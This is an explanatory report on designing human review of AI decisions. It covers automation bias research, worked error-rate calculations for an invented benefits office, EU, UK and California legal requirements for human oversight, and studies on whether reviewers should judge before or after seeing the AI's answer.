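# Where to place human review in AI decision pipelines, and whether a team can do the checking

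## What a human check does and why reviewers miss machine errors

Many organisations use AI systems to help make decisions, such as by scoring job applicants, marking suspicious areas on scans or recommending that an office refuse a benefit claim, and assign staff to catch the systems' mistakes. A human check is a point in such a process where one or more people, called reviewers, can examine an AI output or action and change it. Psychologists and engineers studied how people check automated systems in cockpits and control rooms for decades before current AI, and some of the clearest experiments on missed errors come from that work.

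A human check fails when the reviewer lets a wrong output through or changes a correct one. Whether the check is worth having depends on how often each error happens, and both rates depend partly on where in the process the review takes place.

### From data to appeal

A decision pipeline is the series of steps from the input data, through the AI's output, to an action that affects someone and any later correction. At a hypothetical benefits office, for example, a claimant uploads payslips and a rental contract. Software reads the figures, an AI system applies the rules and produces a yes or a no, the office pays or refuses, and a claimant who disagrees can appeal. People can check the work at several of these steps.

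| Point in the pipeline | What a person does there in the invented office | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI runs | Compares the extracted figures with the documents | The input to the decision |
| Between output and action | Reads the AI's yes or no, then confirms or changes it | One decision, before it affects anyone |
| While the system acts | Watches decisions go out and can halt them | Decisions not yet carried out |
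| After the action | Rereads a sample of closed claims | Past decisions, and the system's settings |
| On appeal | Examines a claim again because the claimant objects | One decision, after the claimant has lived with it |

A late reviewer has more evidence, such as complaints and outcomes, but can repair less of the harm. For example, a tenant who wins an appeal in March may have already lost the flat in January. Appeals also reveal mostly wrongful refusals, because people whom the office wrongly paid have little reason to object.

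AI can be used at more than one step of a decision. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of experiments on people who work with AI, uses a standard division of human information processing into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Any of these stages can be automated. This matters for the check between output and action. If software has also read the payslips and the reviewer sees only its summary, a misread figure reaches both the AI and the reviewer, and nothing on the screen contradicts the wrong answer.

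### In, on and over the loop

Three phrases describe how closely a person follows the system, though not all authors use them the same way. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, so no claim proceeds until the caseworker agrees. A person *on the loop* monitors a system that acts on its own and intervenes when something looks wrong. A person *over the loop* sets the aims and reviews totals, such as each district's monthly refusal rate, but does not normally open individual claims.

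Placing review closer to the individual decision makes some errors easier to catch and others harder. A caseworker who reviews individual claims can spot a misread payslip but can hardly notice that the AI refuses claims from one district twice as often as from another, because that pattern appears only in the totals. A manager who reads the totals can notice the pattern but won't see the payslip.

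*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds a general framework around this kind of division and describes oversight as a control loop. Overseers monitor the system, assess what they find against the goals of the oversight, decide whether to act, and intervene. The intervention changes the system or its output, and the overseers then monitor the result. An intervention can be as small as correcting one output or as large as halting the process or retraining the model.

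The same cycle runs in at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects or stops single outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, developers and others look at results over days or weeks and change the model, the task or the way staff work. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties. People in one layer can pass a problem to another layer. For example, a caseworker who keeps correcting the same kind of payslip error can report it to the developers.

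The positions in this framework are "roles not individuals". Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool, overrides some of its findings and reports suspicious patterns to the people who maintain it. She is both a user and an overseer of the system. Someone designing a check therefore can't rely on a job title such as "human reviewer" and has to establish who monitors, who decides and who can intervene. One of those roles may be empty on the organisation chart.

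According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires a person with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the time left. A caseworker who recognises a wrong refusal but lacks permission to reverse it can monitor but not intervene. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control. Their framework came out of a 2025 research seminar, and they tested its usability on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. That exercise shows where a check could fail, but experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers miss errors.

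### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. It leads to two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* happens when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In the invented office, the caseworker passes a claim with a misread payslip because the AI, which marks doubtful claims in yellow, left it unmarked. A *commission error* happens when a person follows a wrong machine recommendation although other available evidence contradicts it. For example, the AI recommends refusal because of a high income, and the caseworker confirms the refusal although the payslip in the file shows a low income.

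Reviewers may miss machine errors through ordinary inattention, since people also miss things without machines. *Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's final report on a research project for NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment that tested this. Eighty undergraduates each sat alone at a simplified flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each, 100 events called for a response.

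Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six of the events, and on six other occasions it gave a directive that the gauges or map contradicted. The correct answer was on the screen every time, and the experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. The scoring was lenient, since any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing. (The report's discussion section puts the aided group's accuracy on these six events at 65%, but a mean of 2.44 misses implies about 59%.) The aided students made even more errors on the six false directives, following 3.92 of them on average. Only one student followed none of them,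 and 23.1% followed all six.

The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, so the experiment is no argument for removing the aid. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, its users gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided students. On the other 12, they gave about six fewer. If those rates held at other levels of reliability, which is a large assumption, the aid would have stopped improving the overall score once it failed on roughly 20 events in 100 instead of 12. The experiment is evidence that the aid's users caught far fewer of its failures than they could have, since they had accurate instruments and had been warned.

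The students thought the aid was less reliable than it was, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. Telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes may therefore achieve little, because they can believe it and still leave the monitoring to the system.

Records of button presses don't reveal what led to a commission error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence within their reach, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A caseworker shows the weak form if she doesn't open the payslip, and the strong form if she reads it, sees the lower income and assumes that the computer has information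 she lacks. A clearer display of the payslip would not help much with the strong form.

Whole organisations can fall into the strong form. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces the bias to users, technical design and organisational rules. One of its examples is the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. The system did not use AI. People accepted its figures despite substantial evidence against them, even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

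### Experts, practice and newer evidence

Professionals are susceptible too, not only undergraduates working for course credit. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, in both experts and novices. It occurred mostly where other tasks competed for a person's attention, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and the review concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. That conclusion is somewhat too strong for Skitka's data. In her second experiment, teaching students about the two errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors, while adding a second crew member reduced neither.

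The later *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It adds that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

The newer evidence on expertise is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

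For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience reduced the effect, but most of it remained. However, the suggestions were simulated, and a tool that is wrong on 12 of 40 cases would be a poor one to deploy.

Some of the automation bias reported in the literature, however, may reflect who took part in the studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it had specialists doing tasks from their own line of work. Five of the nine that did had recruited online crowdworkers, who gain by finishing fast and have no stake in, say, whether a stranger will reoffend. In *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making*, an experiment in a setting close to the benefits office, participants overrode algorithmic advice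 that other evidence contradicted, but they selectively followed advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. A reviewer who did the same would look alert in a general test but still let through the errors that harm minorities most.

A recent radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, had a mixed result like Skitka's. Participants interpreted images before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was incorrect, with a 9.6-point fall among students.

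Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025, add AI literacy, professional expertise and the effort of verification to the factors that shape the bias. Citing earlier reviews, they also report that people are more likely to trust an output unduly when it is harder to verify, and that higher accuracy can make the bias worse by strengthening trust. Better AI may therefore not make the reviewer's job easier, because as errors become rarer, the reviewer has less reason to expect one in the next case.

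Reviewers can also err by distrusting the machine. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, describes *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject correct predictions because they prefer their own judgement, even after seeing evidence that the algorithm performs better. An override is a reviewer's change to the AI's output, and a *wrong override* changes a correct output.

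### What the check is worth

In the invented office, the AI decides 10,000 claims a month and gets 500 of them wrong. A reviewer sees every case and has a *detection rate* of 60%, meaning they catch 60% of the AI's errors in the cases they review. The reviewer also wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs. Because each claim ends in a yes or a no, every override flips the answer.

The reviewer corrects 300 of the 500 errors and misses 200. The reviewer also changes 190 of the 9,500 correct outputs to wrong ones, so nearly two in five of the 490 overrides are mistakes. At the end of the month, 390 claims are wrong instead of 500. The office has paid for 10,000 reviews and has 110 fewer wrong decisions, about one for every 91 claims reviewed.

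If *e* is the AI's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *w* the rate of wrong overrides among correct outputs, the final error rate is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. The check reduces errors only when *e* × *d* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *w*. For the invented office, that requires a detection rate above 38%. Skitka's students resisted about 35% of the false directives, so they would have fallen just short. This comparison is only a rough one, because the students were working with flight gauges rather than benefit claims, and the office's 60% and 2% figures are invented.

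Now suppose that a new version of the AI gets only 200 claims wrong, while the reviewer works as before. The reviewer corrects 120 errors and creates 196, so the month ends with 276 wrong decisions, compared with 200 from the AI alone. Review now adds errors overall because there are few left to catch, while the reviewer still sees many correct outputs and wrongly changes some of them.

Experiments show a similar pattern on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI agents did the searching and data extraction with only small human audits, and the studies vary widely, so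 neither average predicts the result in a given office. But their 2024 meta-analysis of almost entirely different studies found the same two results.

That earlier analysis, as summarized in *Confirmation bias* (2025), covered 106 experiments. Humans and AI together did better than either alone where the humans were better than the AI at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. The shortfall did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken alone. To find out which situation it is in, an office has to measure the AI's accuracy both with and without a reviewer. Comparing the reviewed system with the old manual process would make both versions of the invented check look successful if the old caseworkers got more than 390 claims wrong.

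## What the law requires of the human check

Two EU laws set many of the requirements for human checks in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions made without human involvement, and the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The UK and California have their own rules.

### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introductory notes give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice read this right as a general ban, which applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation can leave such a decision entirely to a machine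 only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

A designer can therefore put the person in one of two places. A caseworker can take part before the decision, so that it is no longer solely automated. Or the office can use one of the exceptions to let the AI decide alone, but claimants must then be able to give their view, contest the result and have a person intervene. The invented benefits office would probably need a national law for the second option, since people who depend on the money can hardly consent freely. Its AI gets 500 claimants' cases wrong each month, and a check on request would help only those who notice the error and ask.

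The ban is stricter for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Even under an exception, a fully automated decision can use these data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. This limit would apply to an office that decides disability claims, because it relies on health data.

Article 22 does not define how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, reviewed decisions by courts and regulators and concluded that solely automated processing can sometimes include human involvement. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention". The case law does not support reading that phrase literally, which would take every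 decision outside the ban if a caseworker clicked "confirm", even 10,000 times a month.

### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman identified only as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her, and she asked the company what data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly described its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

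The CJEU rejected that argument. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The judges held that a score with such a "determining role" is itself a decision under Article 22. They applied "solely automated" to the production of the score, in which no person took part, so a bank employee's later involvement made no difference. They also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score, and the bank would generally lack the information to explain it.

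The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The same score might fall outside Article 22 if lenders gave it little weight. So an organisation can't establish its legal position from a process diagram alone. It also has to know how often its staff depart from the system's recommendations.

High agreement can mean that staff defer to the AI or that the AI is usually right, and the ruling sets no threshold for telling these apart. In the invented office, the reviewer changes 490 of 10,000 outputs and so agrees with the AI 95.1% of the time. A perfect reviewer, who corrected all 500 errors and changed nothing else, would agree with it 95% of the time. It is also uncertain how far the ruling extends to an office whose caseworkers review its own system, because the judges based their argument about the gap in protection on a situation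 with three parties.

A risk report can significantly affect a person even if it doesn't decide their claim. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) discusses an earlier case about SyRI, a Dutch welfare fraud detection system that produced risk reports on individuals. The claimants argued that submitting a report was itself a decision under Article 22. The court agreed that it affected people significantly but left open whether it met the definition of an automated decision. The court considered this effect when assessing whether the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. An office that uses AI only to choose whom to investigate can therefore face a legal challenge even if Article 22 does not apply.

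### People whom the reviewer never sees

Many pipelines have more steps than a score and a loan decision. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) describes five complications in applying Article 22 to such pipelines.

A process may have enough human input overall but none for some of the people in it. If software rejects incomplete forms by itself and passes the rest to caseworkers, a claimant whose form it misreads as incomplete gets no human judgement. Early automation can also rule out an outcome before a person takes over. A recruiter may choose carefully among ten shortlisted applicants but can't hire someone the software left off the list.

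Suppose the invented office's software rejects 1,000 of the 10,000 claims before a caseworker sees them, with the same 5% error rate as elsewhere. Fifty people then wrongly lose their claims without human review. The reviewer's detection rate is still 60%, because it counts only the errors that reach the reviewer. But the reviewer now corrects 270 of the month's 500 errors instead of 300, and a report that gave only the detection rate would not show this drop.

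Binns and Veale also find it unclear where in a chain of steps the decision lies, and whether an effect is "significant" because the system could harm people or only when it does harm a particular person. Their remaining concern is that focusing on the final step distracts from the earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars recommend new work, thought this perhaps the most important of the five concerns. One of her examples is an algorithm that estimates how much someone is willing to pay. People may use the estimate to decide on insurance, housing or credit, and Article 22 would not apply because a person makes the final decision.

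The SCHUFA ruling came after both the article and the review. It would now cover such an estimate if the person making the final decision relied on it as heavily as the banks relied on the credit score. Binns and Veale doubted that courts could find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic systems, and a single ruling on one kind of score has not proved them wrong. Designers are safer assuming that an automated rejection at any step is a separate decision that needs its own reviewer or exception.

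### What an overseer must be able to do

Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, builds some oversight measures into it and identifies others for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so Article 14 does not prescribe one position for human review in every pipeline, but it does list what the overseers must be able to do.

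| Ability under Article 14 | What it could mean in the invented office |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | The caseworker knows that the software struggles with handwritten payslips |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | The caseworker knows that a claim without a yellow mark can still contain an error |
| Interpret the output correctly | The caseworker knows what triggers a yellow mark |
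| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The caseworker can turn a refusal into a payment |
| Intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop | A supervisor can halt the day's decisions before the letters go out |

The overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and different people may have them, as in the last row. The powers to override and to stop let overseers intervene as well as monitor.

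Article 14 mentions automation bias by name but sets a weaker duty for it, requiring only that the overseer be able to remain aware of it. The students in Skitka's study knew that the aid could fail, yet they still overlooked events it did not flag. A provider could therefore meet this duty with a training module and barely reduce the number of overlooked errors.

The AI Act's human oversight duties do not apply yet. Under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products that EU safety law already regulates. Both dates are from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

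Organisations also lack agreed technical standards that would turn Article 14 into concrete steps. In an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026, Johann Laux, who studies the law of human oversight, gave this as the reason for the delay. He said the International Organization for Standardization was writing a standard on human oversight but was not close to finishing it. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has published a guideline that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, but it does not replace a common standard.

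### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) is unusual in setting a minimum number of reviewers. It covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a camera feed with a database. The deployer may not act or base a decision on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule has an exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but it applies only if EU or national law considers the two-person requirement disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception could remove the second person where a mistake does the most harm. A shopping centre that identifies visitors remotely has no such exception, assuming it is allowed to use the system at all.

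Recital 73, an explanatory note to the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two people to come from the same organisation or different ones, and allows one of them to be the person who operates the system. It also warns against an unnecessary burden.

The important word is "separately", which neither the article nor this part of the recital defines. Article 14(5) does not expressly require an independent double check, in which two people judge the same case without knowing each other's answer. An operator could confirm a match and pass it to a colleague, who sees the first confirmation and adds another. A court might decide that this is not separate verification, but a designer who wants independence would do better to build it into the process than to rely on the word. Article 14 contains no evidence about how much a second person adds in practice.

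The invented office does not use biometric identification, so even if its AI counts as high-risk, one overseer with the right abilities could satisfy Article 14.

### The UK and California

Under the UK's version of the GDPR, a decision is solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", so merely clicking a button is not enough. Designers must still work out what makes involvement meaningful, and time is an obvious factor. If one caseworker in the invented office reviewed all 10,000 claims in a month of 160 working hours, each claim would get just under a minute. Spending six minutes on each claim would take 1,000 hours, which would require just over six full-time caseworkers.

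The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, says in *What if Article 22 doesn't apply to our processing?* that even if human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, the organisation must still follow the general data protection principles and record its lawful basis for using the data. The November 2025 version of this guidance carried a notice that the ICO was reviewing it because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025.

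California's new law, SB 947, is narrower but gives the reviewer a more definite task. Under its final text, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The bill's author called it the first law of its kind in the United States (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026).

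An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision. The employer must give the employee written notice that it relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the decision. The employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. In a dispute, once someone shows that the employer used a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for a large company, but courts can also order other relief. A union contract can waive the law if it does so explicitly and meets certain other conditions.

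The law does not define "primarily", so employers will argue about when corroboration is necessary. It also lets the reviewer corroborate an output with the data that produced it instead of other evidence, such as personnel files, samples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses, so the check can miss errors in that data. Suppose a faulty scanner records a warehouse worker as idle for three hours a day and the system recommends dismissal. A manager who opens the scanner log will find the same three idle hours and can honestly corroborate the recommendation, although talking to the worker's supervisor might have revealed the fault.

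### What the texts leave open

None of these provisions sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum number of wrong overrides. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" and says that oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, so a lawyer could argue that a check which adds errors fails that standard. In the previous section's example, the improved AI gets 200 claims wrong on its own, but the reviewed process ends the month with 276 errors. The reviewer could have every ability in the table above and still make the results worse without breaching any numerical limit in the Act.

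Laux describes two ways to fill this gap. An organisation can use a checklist, giving the overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors and ticking a box, or it can test whether the overseer then works as the instructions intend. He prefers testing but concedes that it is slow and costly, and that checklists are easier to use on a large scale. He also warns that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, so an ineffective check can lead them to trust the system more than they should.

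The law also leaves the choice of reviewer largely open. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the insurance broker Marsh advise organisations to decide what the oversight is for before they appoint anyone. A reviewer checking accuracy needs to know the subject, while one checking legal compliance needs to know the rules. They also argue that some steps are better without a person, such as routine image enhancement, where human intervention would probably cause more errors. They offer no data for this, but it is plausible when few errors remain, because a reviewer may then introduce more than they catch.

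A badly placed reviewer may also take the blame for the system's failures. Laux used the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone". The nearest human absorbs the responsibility for a failure of the technology, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. His example was two Boeing crashes that people at first blamed on the pilots, although an automated system had kept pushing the nose of the plane down. A caseworker who must confirm every claim and has a minute for each would be in a similar position.

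Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 expressly specifies when the caseworker should see the AI's answer. An office could show it together with the claim or withhold it until the caseworker has reached a view.

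## Should the reviewer judge before or after seeing the AI's answer?

People who see an answer before working out their own tend to end up close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A caseworker who opens a claim and reads "refuse" looks for reasons to depart from the refusal instead of starting from the documents. Anchoring can produce automation bias, but it also helps when the AI is right and the reviewer would have been wrong. An office that withholds the AI's answer until the reviewer has decided protects the reviewer's judgment from the AI's mistakes but loses some good advice.

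### Four orders of judgement

In public-sector systems, the AI usually answers first and a person then confirms or changes its answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, point out that officials who work this way never state a judgement of their own. Their example is RisCanvi, a system that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials disagreed with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. (The first figure covers all ratings and the second only the high ones, so they don't reveal how many wrong ratings the officials approved.)

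Showing the reviewer the AI's answer first exposes them to its full influence. This order is also the quickest and cheapest, because a caseworker can approve a claim without working it out. If the final answer matches the AI's, nobody can tell from the record whether the caseworker agreed or didn't look. The screen's design can add to the AI's influence. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, a blog post, describes an imagined support service whose staff see a summary of a student's message and can approve, edit or refer the AI's proposal. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written justification, the design favours approval.

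The office can instead require the caseworker to read the claim and enter a yes or a no before she sees the AI's answer, which she can then adopt or ignore. The AI can't influence her first answer, but that answer anchors her final one. She also has to work out every claim and look again at those where the AI differs, which should take longer. But the office then has her first answer, the AI's answer and her final answer on record for each claim, so it can calculate how accurate she is alone and how often the AI's answer changed hers for better or worse. This would help with the legal problem of high agreement rates, since a first answer that matches the AI's can't be the result of deferring to it.

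The caseworker and the AI can also answer separately, with neither seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the office follows their answer. If they disagree, the office asks another person to decide or applies a fixed rule, such as paying the claim whenever either answer is yes. Neither answer can influence the other, and the office keeps a record of both original answers. The office has to pay for a full human judgement on every claim, plus a second one for each disagreement that a person settles.

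Finally, the AI can prepare the evidence and recommend nothing. It might list the income on each payslip beside an image of the document, mark dates that conflict, and leave the decision to the caseworker. She then has no AI answer to anchor on and may spend less time reading, but her decision can still be skewed if the software leaves out a payslip. The office also can't compare her answer with the AI's unless it has the AI produce one and keeps it hidden from her. The main experiments on whether people should judge before or after seeing the AI's answer all gave participants a recommendation, so the benefits of this arrangement are mostly conjecture.

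### How strongly the first answer pulls

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the first two orders using 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other eight entered provisional diagnoses, then saw the AI's answers and could revise their own.

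When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first group reported it 71% of the time and the judge-first group 65%. The software showed a red flag only when the AI's confidence reached 60%. Just below that threshold, the AI-first group reported 20% of findings and the judge-first group 25%. Just above it, the AI-first group reported 48% and the judge-first group 40%. Both groups saw the same images, so the larger jump in the AI-first group suggests that the flag influenced what they reported.

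The AI's influence was weaker for findings that needed immediate care. Of the urgent findings that the AI flagged, the two groups reported 67% and 65%, compared with 76% and 65% of the less urgent ones. The researchers suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings. However, they planned this comparison only after seeing the main results, and the groups were small.

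Time pressure seems to strengthen anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, final estimates fell roughly halfway between the expert's own assessment and the AI's. The experts moved towards the AI whether or not its advice would improve their estimate, and moved further when they had to hurry. A caseworker with one minute per claim would probably anchor more than one with six. Anchoring does not always change the decision, though. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, trainee radiologists gave higher likelihood scores with AI assistance, but this had no significant effect on the final risk categories.

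A human's first answer can influence a reviewer at least as much as an AI's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first reading when it came from an AI than when it came from a human.

Seeing the AI's answer first can also make reviewers less likely to admit doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants without a financial incentive withheld judgement about 35% of the time when they had no advice and 1% of the time when they had it. With money at stake, participants who had advice still withheld judgement only 7% of the time. A caseworker who would have asked for another payslip may therefore settle for a yes or a no after seeing the AI's answer. An office can ask for the caseworker's first judgement before showing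 that answer, and include "can't tell yet" among the options.

### Fewer copied errors, similar accuracy

Judging before seeing the AI's answer should help most when the AI is wrong. In an experiment designed by Agudo and colleagues, 150 laypeople in Spain read witness statements and judged three defendants with advice from a fictitious AI, which was wrong about the third. Across this experiment and a second one, wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when participants saw it before judging. The design measures the harm from wrong advice, but an office also needs to know how much of the benefit of correct advice its staff would lose by judging first.

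In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested both orders. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give an answer before seeing it and then update that answer.

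When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its suggestion chose its wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the three slower designs. They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% in the slower designs and 49% among people with no AI. Across all questions, the immediate and slower designs scored almost the same, at 56% and 57%.

Agudo and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence for judging first, but those figures combine all three slower designs, which did not differ significantly from one another. The benefit may have come from pausing to think rather than from committing to an answer. The participants were also crowdworkers on a low-stakes task, and the AI was a simulation that predates current language models.

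The radiologists' overall accuracy was also similar in both orders: 91% for AI-first and 90% for judge-first. The AI alone scored 94%. Overall accuracy hardly distinguishes the groups, because only 7% of the findings were present and a radiologist who marked everything absent would have scored 93%. Fogliato and colleagues also looked at the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least. When the AI was right about these, the AI-first group scored 96% and the judge-first group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the AI-first group scored 62% and the judge-first group 66%.

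Seeing the AI's answer early thus raised accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when the AI was wrong. If those differences held elsewhere, AI-first review would be more accurate whenever the AI was right more than two-thirds of the time. This threshold is very rough, because the estimates have standard errors of up to four points. Still, judging first can reduce copied errors without improving overall accuracy, because reviewers also lose some of the benefit of the AI's correct answers, which far outnumber the wrong ones when the AI is accurate.

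The best evidence involving a language model is a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases, using a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. The 27 who saw the AI's diagnoses first scored 85%. The other 43 scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI, so either order was better than no AI.

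The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only a gap of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. The AI alone scored 87% in the main analysis, well above the unaided doctors, so seeing its answer early could help them more than it would help doctors who matched the AI. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the cases were written summaries, so doctors did not have to question or examine a patient.

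Older experiments on predicting crime or failure to appear in court also produced conflicting results. Green and Chen found in 2019 that people were most accurate when they made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's, although Fogliato and colleagues call the gain marginal. An earlier experiment by Fogliato, published in 2021, detected no difference between predicting before and after seeing the algorithm's prediction.

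### Holding on to the first answer

Judging first works only if people reconsider when the AI disagrees with them. The radiologists rarely did. They changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, and revised only 5% of those that conflicted with the AI, even though it was more accurate than they were. They often spent little time looking at its answers. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, laypeople predicting reoffending also adjusted their predictions in only a minority of cases after seeing a computer's. They had some reason for caution, because they knew the program was right 68% of the time.

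The AI-first radiologists seemed to take disagreement more seriously. When they saw a finding the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the judge-first group. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%, though some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

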